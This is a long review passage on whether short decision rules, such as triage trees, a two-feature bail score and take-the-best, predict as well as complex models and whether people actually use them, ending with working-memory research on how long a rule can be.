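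To show that a doctor could perform this well without calculating probabilities, Green and Mehr worked out how two simple rules, the tree and a tally, would have classified the patients. The tally assigned a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven findings were present. Both rules did about as well as the chart and the residents, and the tree was no better than the tally. This is evidence of accuracy on records from one small hospital. Nothing in the study indicates that any resident used the tree. Luan and colleagues nevertheless write that emergency doctors have used it, and that it predicted better than logistic regression.

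The residents' decisions improved, but the cause is uncertain. In an editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) doubts that the intervention was as simple as one talk, because residents also received informal feedback over several months. Green and Mehr could not rule out that residents were more careful because they expected someone to review their decisions.

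*Decision rule improves cardiac triage* describes a study by Reilly and colleagues (2002) at a 700-bed hospital in Cook County, which adopted a short rule based on the electrocardiogram and three other findings. They compared 207 patients from before the change with 1,008 from after it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital. In research by Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), which *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises, military officers trained in fast-and-frugal heuristics made decisions as accurately as officers trained in more complex methods. That suggests professionals can apply short rules without losing accuracy, though not that the rules made them more accurate.

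### A bail rule with two features

In many American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial on a promise to return, or must first post bail. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a way to write a short rule for decisions like this, which they call select-regress-and-round:

1. Select: choose at most *k* features, adding one at a time according to how much each improves the fit.
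2. Regress: fit a logistic regression to those features alone, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
3. Round: rescale the weights so that the largest has size *M*, then round each to a whole number.

If the fitted weights are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and *M* is 3, the rescaled weights are 3, 1.25 and −0.75, which round to 3, 1 and −1. A person can then add up the points without a computer.

For bail, Jung and colleagues skipped the selection step and used two features already known to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date: age and earlier failures to appear. With *M* set to 10, they obtained these points:

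| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One possible policy is to release everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed court twice gets 2 + 8 = 10 points and goes home. A 22-year-old who has missed it once gets 6 + 6 = 12 and must post bail. Age can make up for a worse record, so this is not a noncompensatory rule like take-the-best. Yet with this cutoff it gives the same decisions as a very short rule set:

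- If the defendant is under 26 and has missed court at least once, require bail.
- If the defendant is under 31 and has missed court at least twice, require bail.
- If the defendant is under 51 and has missed court at least three times, require bail.
- If no rule applies, release.

Jung and colleagues built and tested the rule on different parts of a set of 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later failed to appear in court. Under the rule, judges would release an estimated 84% without bail, and 13.6% of all defendants would fail to appear. About half as many people would have to post bail. Rules based on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, did almost exactly as well as the two-feature rules, although the forest used 64 features.

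The comparison with judges depends on an estimate, because nobody knows whether defendants who were required to post bail would have returned to court without it. Jung and colleagues filled these gaps with a statistical model. Its estimates could be wrong if judges had noticed something relevant that the records left out, such as a defendant's manner in court. To test this, they calculated how the estimates would change if a hidden trait doubled the odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimated failure rates typically moved by about half a percentage point, or about one point when they used tripling instead of doubling. An error of that size could make the 0.3-point rise somewhat larger, but it would still be small compared with a 15-point increase in releases.

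Consistency explains part of the gain. Some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only half, although they saw similar cases. Judges released young defendants who had missed court four or more times about as often as older defendants who had missed it once. Any fixed rule, short or complicated, would remove such differences. No judge in the study used the rule. The study measured the rule's accuracy on records and estimated its benefit, but did not test how judges would apply its points or how often they would overrule it.

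### Warning signs of bank failure

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), a study by psychologists and Bank of England economists, examined which signs could have predicted the bank failures of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. It covered 116 banks that each had more than 100 billion dollars in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, including many that governments rescued.

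For each of eleven indicators, Aikman and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best separated banks that failed from banks that survived. They scored each cutoff by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 100 percentage points for a perfect indicator and zero for a useless one. (They report this as a loss, which is half the difference with the sign reversed.) The leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets, scored about 40 points with a cutoff of 4.15%. The more complicated risk-based capital ratio scored only about 22. It gives safer assets less weight, and regulators had introduced these weights to measure risk more accurately. But another simple measure, the share of a bank's assets that it could quickly turn into cash, scored only about 14.

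Aikman and colleagues then combined four of the best indicators in a fast-and-frugal tree:

1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, raise a red flag.
2. Else, if the bank's stock-market value is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, raise a red flag.
3. Else, if its wholesale funding (borrowing from other institutions and markets) is below 177 billion dollars, give a green flag.
4. Else, if its ratio of loans to deposits is below 1.4, give a green flag.
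5. Else, raise a red flag.

The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed government support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so it gets a red flag at the tree's first question. Aikman and colleagues conclude that such trees can perform about as well as regressions that use more information. But they took the cutoffs from the same banks the tree classifies, chose the order of the questions by economic judgement, and call the tree purely illustrative. It describes one crisis and might help in the next, but the study doesn't test whether supervisors who use it make better decisions.

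Other research supports the choice of simple indicators more than the tree itself. Correia, Luck and Verner found in *Failing Banks* (2024) that simple accounting measures made American bank failures highly predictable in data from 1865 to 2023. But a long regression can also use simple measures, so this is not evidence that four questions are enough.

### Where larger models do better

Jung and colleagues also tested select-regress-and-round on 22 public data sets, on subjects such as credit approval and heart disease. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression on all the features. A random forest averaged 92%. The researchers chose only tasks that a person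 could plausibly learn, so they left out images, for example, where a handful of pixels would be of little use.

They explain the modest size of the loss by treating a short rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise. If the full model's scores follow a normal curve in each class, with equal variance, then

AUC<sub>short</sub> = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(AUC<sub>full</sub>) / √(1 + γ))

γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class, and Φ converts standard deviations on a normal curve back into a probability. With a full model at 92% and γ at 0.5, the short rule reaches 87%. In this account, dropping features always lowers accuracy, whereas in the argument about overfitting, a simpler method could predict better than a complex one.

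Defenders of short rules reply that comparing average accuracy, with plenty of data from a stable world, leaves out much of what matters in practice, such as the harm done by different errors. Suppose one rule misses 5 heart attacks and raises 400 false alarms, while another misses 15 and raises 200. The second makes far fewer errors, but if a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, its total harm equals that of 950 false alarms, against 650 for the first. A tree whose exits suit the stakes can therefore be better than a more accurate model with the wrong cutoff. However, this is an argument for choosing the cutoff carefully, and a larger model can adjust its cutoff more finely than a three-cue tree, which has only four exit patterns.

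The argument from small samples is stronger. In simulations with three cues, Luan and colleagues compared fast-and-frugal trees with a statistical model that combines all the cues optimally when its parameters are right. When both had to learn from examples, the statistical model needed about 200 cases to outperform the trees. The hospital trial had 89 patients and the crisis study 116 banks, so this argument could apply to both. It can't explain the bail result, because 165,000 cases are enough to train a large model, and the two-feature rule still performed about as well.

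Conditions can also change after a model has learned from the past. Aikman and colleagues simulated this for capital requirements, the funds that a bank must hold against losses. A simple rule required £8 for every £100 of corporate loans. A complex rule used default rates from the previous five years, so its requirements fell during calm periods and were too low when defaults returned. For a typical loan portfolio, capital under the complex rule fell short about ten times as often as intended, while capital under the simple rule never did. The simple rule required more capital on average, but fixed charges for each credit rating still did better than the complex rule when set to require the same average amount. With about 20 years of past data instead of five, the complex rule met its target. For the riskiest loans, it did much better than the simple rule even with five years of data, falling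 short in about 6% of years compared with 30%, although it required far more capital.

*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) applies the argument about uncertainty to household assistants, which must interpret requests such as "place a fruit on the table" for different users. The paper's system outperformed baselines built on large language models. But it combines simple heuristics with logical reasoning, learned concepts and its own language model, so the result doesn't show how well short rules work by themselves.

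Changing conditions do not always favour the short rule. The leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which, unlike most others, already had to keep it above a legal minimum. Aikman and colleagues infer that an indicator's usefulness may depend on whether regulators already limit it. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang (2016) studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and likewise found that capital ratios predicted failure better for some banks than for others. If a regulator adopted the four-question tree, banks would have a reason to keep their leverage ratios just above 4.1%, and the first question might then be much less informative than it was in 2006.

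## Do people decide by a few short rules?

A short rule can sort patients or defendants accurately even if no doctor or judge has followed it. To learn whether people follow short rules, marketing researchers have studied shoppers who reduce a long list of products to a handful, and psychologists have asked volunteers to pick the better of two companies. Ramon and colleagues cite one of the shopping studies to defend short explanations.

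### How car buyers narrow the field

American car buyers can choose from more than 350 models but typically consider fewer than ten, according to Dzyabura's *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies* (2012). Marketing researchers call those few the consideration set. Hauser, Toubia and colleagues studied how people select it in *Disjunctions of Conjunctions, Cognitive Simplicity, and Consideration Sets* (2010).

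Researchers interviewed just under 40 car buyers, who went through 100 real cars and explained which ones they would consider. Judges who did not know the researchers' hypotheses then watched the recordings and classified each buyer's way of deciding. *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics (and the fast-and-frugal paradigm)* (Hauser, 2011) reports that 76% of the buyers decided quickly and used noncompensatory rules.

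Buyers typically had one list of features that a car must have, but some had more than one. One buyer would consider a Toyota Yaris for its styling, roomy interior and low fuel consumption, and also an Infiniti sedan as "a kind of a hotrod". Hotrods usually have little room and use a lot of fuel, so the two cars could not have met the same list of requirements.

Hauser also explains why it can be rational to consider only a few products. Looking at one more car costs the buyer something, such as an afternoon and a test drive. If *u*<sub>i</sub> is the still uncertain value of car *i* and *s* is the cost of a closer look, it is worth adding another car to the first *n* only if

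E[max(*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n+1</sub>)] − E[max(*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>)] > *s*

Suppose a buyer is choosing among cars whose values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best of *n* cars is then worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 75 for three cars, 80 for four and about 83 for five. If a closer look at each car costs 4, the buyer should look at a fourth car but not a fifth. This accounts for a small consideration set but not for a short rule, because the buyer could pick those four cars with a weighted sum of fifty features.

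### Rules joined by "or"

To capture what they had heard in the interviews, Hauser and colleagues proposed a model called disjunctions of conjunctions. A disjunction joins its parts by "or", just as a conjunction joins them by "and". Someone shopping for a handheld GPS device might consider anything that fits this description:

(black-and-white screen *and* small *and* high resolution) *or* (colour screen *and* large)

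Hauser and colleagues call each conjunction a pattern. In the terms used for the bank's loan policy, each pattern is a rule for the outcome "consider", and the default is "do not consider". A condition can be negative, such as "the price is not $399".

Several older models of choice are special cases of this model. If every pattern has one condition, a single attractive feature is enough. If the only pattern covers every feature, the product has to be acceptable in all respects, like a job that meets all of Simon's aspiration levels. The model can also express a rule such as "at least two of these four features must be acceptable", but this takes six patterns, one for each pair of features. A shopper could state that rule in one short sentence, so counting patterns can make a rule look more complicated than it is for the person using it.

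The main alternative is the additive model, which gives each feature a number of points and predicts that the shopper will consider any product whose total reaches a threshold. It is usually compensatory, but it can give the same results as a conjunction. If three features are worth one point each, all others are worth nothing, and the threshold is three, only products with all three features pass. An additive model may therefore predict well even when the shopper doesn't add up points.

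### Why the patterns need a limit

Disjunctions of conjunctions can fit any set of choices if their size is unlimited. If a shopper considers seven devices, seven patterns that each list every feature of one device will reproduce the choices perfectly but be nearly useless for predicting the shopper's response to a new device. Hauser and colleagues therefore limited each pattern to *S* conditions and each person to *P* patterns, and called these limits cognitive simplicity.

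Their GPS devices had 16 features. If a pattern can require a feature, rule it out or ignore it, there are C(16, *s*) × 2<sup>*s*</sup> patterns with exactly *s* conditions, where C(16, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features out of 16. The total grows quickly with *S*:

| *S* | Patterns with exactly *S* conditions | Patterns with at most *S* conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 32 |
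| 2 | 120 × 4 = 480 | 512 |
| 3 | 560 × 8 = 4,480 | 4,992 |
| 4 | 1,820 × 16 = 29,120 | 34,112 |

Each person judged only 32 devices, so with *S* = 4 there are more than a thousand possible patterns for every answer, and many will fit by chance. Suppose every four-condition pattern matches exactly two of the 32 devices, and someone with no rule picks seven devices at random. The chance that both matching devices are among the seven is 7/32 × 6/31, or about 4%. About 1,200 of the 29,120 four-condition patterns would then match two chosen devices and no rejected ones.

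### How well did the short patterns predict?

In the main experiment, a representative sample of Germans marked which of the 32 devices they would consider. Hauser and colleagues estimated a rule for each person from these answers, then tested it on a second set of devices that the same person had judged. They compared two methods of finding short patterns with ten benchmarks, which were five kinds of decision rule, each estimated in two ways.

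| Prediction method | Correct on the second set |
|---|---|
| Short patterns (two methods) | 82.2% and 81.9% |
| Best additive model | 80.6% |
| Patterns without the limits (two methods) | 80.4% and 75.7% |
| Predicting that the person considers nothing | 77.5% |

The short patterns predicted best, but only by a small margin. People considered only about 22.5% of the devices, or seven out of 32, so predicting that they would consider none does well. The better of the two short-pattern methods gets about one and a half more devices right out of 32 than that prediction, and about half a device more than the additive model.

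However, a hit rate can understate a model's usefulness when most answers are "no". Suppose someone considers 7 of 32 devices. Predicting that they consider none is right for 25 devices, or 78%. A model that names seven devices, four of them correctly, makes six mistakes and is right for 26, or 81%. The scores are close, but only the model identifies any of the devices the person considers.

Hauser and colleagues therefore also used a measure from information theory, which rates predictions by how much they reduce uncertainty. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* is

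H(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

In the example, the uncertainty about each device is H(7/32), or 0.76 bits, before any prediction. After the model's prediction, it averages 7/32 × H(4/7) + 25/32 × H(3/25), or 0.63 bits. The model thus removes 17% of the uncertainty, while always predicting "nothing" removes none. The short patterns beat all ten benchmarks on both hit rates and this information measure. They did so again with American students instead of the German sample, with text descriptions instead of pictures, and with different answer formats.

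A model made of short rules predicted these shoppers best, but only with the limits in place. When Hauser and colleagues removed the limits, both methods did worse than the additive model, and one did worse than predicting "nothing". This makes it less certain that the shoppers used short rules, because the limits could have helped for either of two reasons. Shoppers may use few conditions, in which case the limits excluded rules that nobody follows. Or the limits may only have prevented overfitting, as restrictions on a model often do when data are few, regardless of how the shoppers decided.

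Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations. Machine learning researchers call such a restriction complexity control, and Hauser later described cognitive simplicity as its analogue in consumer decisions. A model that is too simple to be true can still predict better than a more flexible one, as with Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial temperatures. A model with two conditions might therefore best predict the choices of a shopper who checks five. More answers from each person would help to distinguish the explanations. As answers accumulate, the best value of *S* should keep rising if the limit only prevents overfitting, but level off if shoppers really check few features.

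The experiment also provides little evidence that people use several rules. Under one of the two methods, only 7.1% of respondents needed two patterns, and a single conjunction was enough for nearly everyone else. Respondents considered about seven devices each, so a second pattern would be hard to detect even if it existed. Still, the finding supports the idea of one short list of requirements more than the idea of a set of rules.

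### Longer lists for bigger purchases

Dzyabura's thesis also describes a later study of car buyers that involved 53 features. Noncompensatory rules again predicted people's decisions better than compensatory ones. According to Hauser, the buyers fell into four main groups. Three screened cars by brand, by body type or by both, but the fourth weighed a larger number of features against one another.

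In another experiment that Hauser summarises, more than 200 people described their rules for choosing a car to an agent who would buy on their behalf. They had a reasonable chance of winning a car worth $40,000, and their answers determined which one, so they had good reason to be accurate. Most of the rules were simple, and most had a noncompensatory part. But Hauser's example of a typical participant, "Maria", had nine requirements. She wanted a stylish, sporty coupe with a sunroof, good handling, moderate fuel use and a moderate price, in any colour but black, white or silver. Her rule is a single conjunction, which makes it simple in one respect, but it has more than twice as many conditions as the longest patterns in the table of GPS patterns.

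People may need only a much simpler rule to screen cheap products that they buy often. Hauser suggests that people choose which deodorants to consider largely by whether they recognise the brand, whereas nobody who described their rules for cars relied on brand recognition. The number of conditions people use seems to depend on how much is at stake and how much the products differ.

The rule someone screens by can also differ from what they value. Any buyer would rather pay less for the same car, but Hauser admits to ruling out cars that were too cheap as well as those that were too expensive. A very cheap car probably lacks features the buyer wants, so ignoring it avoids a wasted test drive. A reader who saw only the rule "the price must be at least 20,000" might wrongly infer that the buyer likes high prices.

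Shoppers may not have a rule until someone asks them for it. Hauser, Dong and Ding (2011) gave people three difficult tasks designed to reveal their rules for choosing cars, in varying order. Each task predicted a person's later choices better if the person had already done another task. One participant explained that comparing the features had made clear "what I actually preferred". The effect was still present when people chose again a week later, and a similar study of mobile phones found it after three weeks. People can therefore work out a stable rule for themselves, but an experiment may test them before they have done so.

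### Take-the-best when facts cost money

Take-the-best decides between two options on the first cue that separates them. It is easier to test because it predicts exactly what people look up and when they stop. In *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic* (2000), Bröder reported four experiments. In two of them, volunteers played a stockbroker predicting which of two fictional companies would have the more profitable shares. They could first buy up to four facts about the companies, such as whether each was well established.

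About 65% of the volunteers made choices that fitted take-the-best when these facts were expensive, compared with only about 15% when the facts were cheap or free. In each of the four experiments, some volunteers did not use the heuristic. The stockbroker game also made take-the-best easy to use, because Bröder told the volunteers how reliable each cue was and let them buy cues only in order of validity.

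Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), let people buy the cues in any order. Their volunteers first practised on 60 pairs of companies with all four cues visible, and then had to pay a penny per cue on 120 further pairs. A purchase was unnecessary, by the standards of take-the-best, if an earlier cue had already separated the two companies. The last column of the table counts people who searched in order of validity and made unnecessary purchases on fewer than 20% of trials. (The one person in the first experiment swapped two cues that were almost equally valid.)

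| Experiment | Conditions | Trials with an unnecessary purchase | People who fitted take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help with the order of the cues; prize of 10p or 5p | 64% with the 10p prize, 15% with the 5p prize | 1 of 16 |
| 2 | Hint about the order; prize of 5p | 44% | 4 of 12 |
| 3 | Hint about the order; prize of 5p; no element of chance | 25% | 11 of 24 |

As in Bröder's experiments, people bought less when a cue cost more relative to the prize. But the low figure of 15% in the first experiment is misleading, because some people bought cues in a more or less random order and others guessed on most trials without buying any. Only one person ranked the four cues correctly and bought them in that order, and even this person guessed on 68% of the trials. This supports the objection that take-the-best looks simple only after someone has put the cues in order.

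Newell and Shanks designed the third experiment to favour the heuristic as much as they could. The better company always won, so bad luck could not make people distrust a good cue. Take-the-best was right on 112 of the 120 pairs and would have earned £3.50. Buying every cue on every trial would have earned £1.20, less than the £3.00 expected from guessing. One volunteer bought every cue and ended with £0.75. Another never made an unnecessary purchase, was right just as often and earned £3.47. Although take-the-best was clearly the most profitable strategy this time, fewer than half of the volunteers fitted it.

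Take-the-best gives the wrong answer on eight of the pairs. In one of these, the first company has only the best feature and the second has all the others. On the computer, where people had to pay to uncover each feature one at a time, 11 of the 24 volunteers got all eight pairs wrong, as take-the-best predicts. When the same volunteers saw these pairs on paper, with every feature visible for free, only two got all eight wrong. Most of those who had relied on one feature when they had to pay used more when they could see them all at once.

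### Do people use short rules to save effort?

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed a general account of such changes in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008), a review of its authors' own experiments, summarises it. In this account, people have several strategies and choose among them by trading accuracy against effort, which depends on the number and type of elementary steps a strategy requires. By a rough count, a weighted sum for two companies with four cues takes 23 steps: eight readings, eight multiplications, six additions and one comparison. Take-the-best needs only two readings and one comparison if the first cue separates the companies.

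Several findings fit this account. When people have little time, they look up fewer facts and tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, much as take-the-best requires. Bröder and his co-workers kept the price of information the same and varied how much take-the-best would earn relative to a weighted sum. Across eleven experimental conditions, the share of people who used take-the-best rose with its relative payoff, with a correlation of 0.83. Because the price of information stayed the same, reluctance to spend money cannot alone explain why people used take-the-best. Even so, a substantial minority in every condition used the less profitable strategy, and none of the 15 personality traits Bröder's group tested explained who did.

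A further experiment by Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer (2003) counts against the idea that people use short rules because weighing everything is hard work. If that were the reason, people should use the rules more when their minds are busy. Half of the volunteers had to count how often the digit nine occurred in a stream of numbers while they chose between companies. Take-the-best had a slight advantage in earnings, but only 26% of these volunteers used it, compared with 60% of those without the extra task. Most of the others used compensatory strategies, even while counting nines.

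Bröder and Newell conclude that following a strategy took little effort in these experiments, but working out which strategy suited the game took a lot. This would explain why the busy volunteers were less likely to discover that take-the-best paid better. It would also explain another surprise, that the people who used take-the-best in games that rewarded it were slightly more intelligent than the others. When the payoffs changed after 80 rounds, most people kept to the strategy they had adopted, even when it no longer paid, and had apparently stopped thinking about how to decide.

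People also tend to start by gathering a lot of information and learn only later, if at all, that they can ignore some of it. In another experiment by Newell and his colleagues, 38% of the volunteers kept paying for a cue that had no value. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use short rules by default, at least when information is easy to get.

The pattern reverses when people have to rely on memory. Bröder and Schiffer (2003), in *'Take The Best' versus simultaneous feature matching*, studied decisions based on memorised facts. In a later experiment of this type, volunteers learned details about the suspects in an imaginary crime, such as their clothing, and then judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was much more common in these experiments than in those that showed the facts on a screen. An additional task now made people use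 it more, as Payne, Bettman and Johnson would predict. People used it less if they had memorised the details as pictures instead of words, presumably because a picture brings back several details at once.

Finding or recalling the facts therefore seems to take more effort than combining them. Newell and Shanks repeat an example by David Shanks and David Lagnado to show that combining many facts need not involve a long calculation. If pegs in a board mark a set of data points, and a long rod is attached to the pegs with elastic bands, the rod will settle along the regression line, although nothing has computed a regression. A brain that processes many signals at once might likewise weigh several cues with no more effort than one.

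This conclusion may not extend to shopping. The experiments that Bröder and Newell reviewed had at most three options and six cues, and nearly all the cues had only two values. Choosing between two companies with four cues each involves eight facts, while choosing among 32 GPS devices with 16 features each involves 512. Reading that many facts is itself a lot of work, so Payne, Bettman and Johnson's account could be right about the shoppers even though it fails for the stockbroker game. Bröder and Newell expect weighing everything to become laborious in very complex decisions.

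### The same choices from different processes

Most of these studies infer people's strategies from their choices. Benjamin Hilbig (2010), in *Reconsidering "Evidence" for Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics*, objects that choices consistent with a heuristic do not prove that the person used it, because different strategies often lead to the same choice. In Newell and Shanks's third experiment, a person who weighed all four cues perfectly would still have agreed with take-the-best on 112 of the 120 pairs, or 93%. A researcher who took that agreement as proof of take-the-best would have misclassified this person.

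Hilbig and Tobias Richter (2011) made a similar argument against Gigerenzer and Brighton in a dispute about the recognition heuristic, the rule that people pick the only city they recognise, whatever else they know about it. The dispute concerned an experiment in which 28 Germans judged the sizes of American cities. They picked a recognised city 98% of the time when they had learned that it had an international airport, and still picked it 82% of the time when they had learned that it had none. The original researchers took the drop of 16 percentage points as evidence that people do not ignore other cues.

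In *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011) reply that the average hides two groups. Of the 28 volunteers, 17 picked the recognised city at least 31 times out of 32 even though they knew it had no airport. The others seem to have guessed or followed some other strategy. Hilbig and Richter had counted only nine people as users of the heuristic, because they required it to account for at least 96% of a person's choices. Brighton and Gigerenzer call this standard unrealistic, since well-known theories of choice typically predict 75% to 80% of decisions between two options. They argue that critics should instead specify a rival model and compare how well the two predict. Marewski and colleagues (2010) did this with five models that weigh recognition together with other cues, and none predicted better than the recognition heuristic.

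They are right that no strategy should have to predict almost every choice, because people make slips, and they can reasonably ask for a definite rival. But comparing models cannot fully answer Hilbig, for the same reason that the GPS experiment could not establish that shoppers use short rules. Marewski's rival models all included the recognition heuristic as a special case and had adjustable parameters. The heuristic had no adjustable parameters to overfit, so it could have predicted as well as the rivals even if some people used other cues. Some people evidently do use them. In another study, which Bröder and Newell cite, additional knowledge affected the decisions of half the participants under conditions ideal for the heuristic.

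Evidence about the decision process is more useful here. Newell and Shanks recorded each purchase, so they could see whether people stopped at the first cue that separated the companies. Memory searches can't be observed directly, but response times offer some evidence about them. In *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, Bröder and Gaissmaier (2007) reanalysed response times from five published experiments with 415 participants and added a new experiment. If people retrieve one cue at a time and stop at the first difference, they should take longer when that difference comes later in the order. Matching all the cues at once could produce the same choices, but there would be no particular reason to expect this pattern in response times.

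People whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer to decide the more cues the rule would have required them to retrieve. The number of cues also explained the response times better than the similarity of the options or the difficulty of the decision did. In one experiment, several people appeared to use an even simpler strategy, checking the cues in whatever order came to mind most easily. These response times are the best evidence that some people really search step by step and stop early, rather than merely choosing as if they did. The evidence applies to decisions from memory, where take-the-best is most common.

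Even people who stop early may not be following a separate rule. Bröder and Newell describe an alternative in which everyone collects evidence until they are confident enough, and people differ only in how much confidence they require. In Newell and Shanks's first experiment, the best cue had a validity of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the company it pointed to. The next cue had a validity of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. If both pointed to the same company, the odds multiplied to 12 to 1, a 92% probability. Someone who wants to be 75% sure can stop after the best cue, as take-the-best prescribes, but someone who wants to be 90% sure needs another cue and so appears to break the stopping rule.

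Bröder and Newell think existing data cannot show whether people use separate strategies or a single process with an adjustable threshold, although one analysis by Newell and others favoured the threshold account even after allowing for its greater flexibility. If the threshold account is right, the number of cues a person checks varies from one decision to the next, depending on how soon the evidence becomes strong enough, rather than being fixed by a rule.

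Some people therefore do decide by short rules in some situations. Many will stop at one cue if they have to pay for each fact or recall it from memory, and a short list of requirements predicts fairly well which of many products a shopper will consider. When a few facts are in plain view, most people use more of them than take-the-best allows. None of these experiments found a general limit on how many conditions people will use, and Maria's nine requirements suggest that for an important purchase the number can be higher than the limits in the GPS model.

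## What do the limits of working memory imply for the length of a rule?

Working memory, where people keep information while they use it, holds only a few items. This may not mean that a rule should have only a few conditions, because the best-known limits on memory come from experiments in which people had to recall things they could no longer see, whereas someone reading a rule can usually look at it again. Ramon and colleagues argue from limited mental capacity when they cite John Sweller's work on mental load in support of short explanations.

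### Seven items or four?

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a single tone and had to say which of several numbered tones it was. They rarely made mistakes with four tones, but often did with five or more. Miller measured this limit in bits, where *n* bits are enough to tell 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely alternatives apart. The limit for pitch was about 2.5 bits, or about six tones. For the taste of salt water it was 1.9 bits, or about four strengths. The average over all such judgements was 2.6 bits, which Miller puts at about 6.5 categories.

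In the other kind of experiment, people heard a list and repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), seven or eight decimal digits, or five one-syllable words. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks. A chunk is a familiar group that a person treats as one unit, however much information it contains. If memory held a fixed number of bits instead, someone who can repeat seven decimal digits (23 bits) would manage only two or three words, because a decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and a word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10.

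People can therefore remember more by building larger chunks. None of the people tested could repeat 18 binary digits after hearing them once. But someone who splits the list 101 000 100 111 001 110 into threes and knows the value of each group has to remember only the six digits 5 0 4 7 1 6. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised this kind of grouping until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

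Miller warned against treating the seven categories and the seven remembered items as signs of a single limit, and suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, regards seven as a rough estimate and argues for a smaller capacity. People often remember more by silently repeating the items or grouping them. When experiments prevent this, most adults can keep only three to five chunks in mind. Cowan suggests that this is the capacity of attention, and that other temporary stores lose information over time instead of filling up.

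Neither number limits how many conditions a written rule can have. The experiments on tones tested fine distinctions along one scale, while a condition such as "income below 20,000" requires only a yes or a no. People can make several of these simpler judgements at once. In one experiment that Miller describes, listeners heard sounds that varied in eight ways, each with two possible values. They took in 6.9 of the 8 bits available, enough to tell about 120 kinds of sound apart.

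The memory experiments test recall of lists that people can no longer consult, and they measure capacity in chunks. The number of chunks in a rule depends on the reader, so it can't be counted from the text alone. A loan officer might remember "income below 20,000 and no guarantor" as one chunk, a single type of applicant. A new colleague would have to remember two conditions, or more if "guarantor" is an unfamiliar word.

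### Variables that interact

A limit that applies even when people can see all the information would be more relevant to written explanations. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) looked for one in *How many variables can humans process?* by testing how well people understand interactions. Suppose a missed payment raises the risk of default more among low earners than among high earners. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on the other. If that difference between low and high earners is larger among applicants without a guarantor, the interaction is three-way.

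The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. They saw bar charts of invented data on everyday topics and completed sentences to match them. One sentence described how the preference for fresh over frozen cakes differed between chocolate and carrot cakes. Each variable had two values, so a chart needed four bars for a two-way interaction, eight for a three-way and 16 for a four-way. More complex problems normally also contain more to read, so Halford and colleagues compared a pair of three-way interactions with a single four-way interaction, keeping the amount of text and the number of bars about the same.

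Halford and colleagues found that people were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. Several participants complained that they kept losing information, even though the charts were in front of them. The researchers conclude that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

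This is good evidence that putting information on a page does not remove every limit, though it comes from a small group and one unusual task. People ordinarily deal with complexity by breaking it up. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study, gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people can't easily split them into parts. So the limit of four applies to variables that a person has to relate to one another at once, which a rule with five conditions does not necessarily require.

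Halford was concerned about operators in workplaces such as control rooms, where an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves out some relevant facts (University of Queensland, 2005). A reader overwhelmed by an explanation might do the same and come away with a simple but wrong idea of the model.

### Cognitive load theory

Sweller instead asked why students who solve many exercises sometimes learn little from them. A student who works backwards from the goal has to keep track of the goal, the current state of the problem and the steps that might connect them. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller argued that this leaves little capacity for noticing the general method the exercise is supposed to teach.

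Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which grew out of Sweller's work, divides it into intrinsic load, which comes from the material, and extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. A diagram with its labels on another page adds extraneous load because readers have to remember one while looking at the other. A rule list can do the same if readers have to remember which earlier conditions were false.

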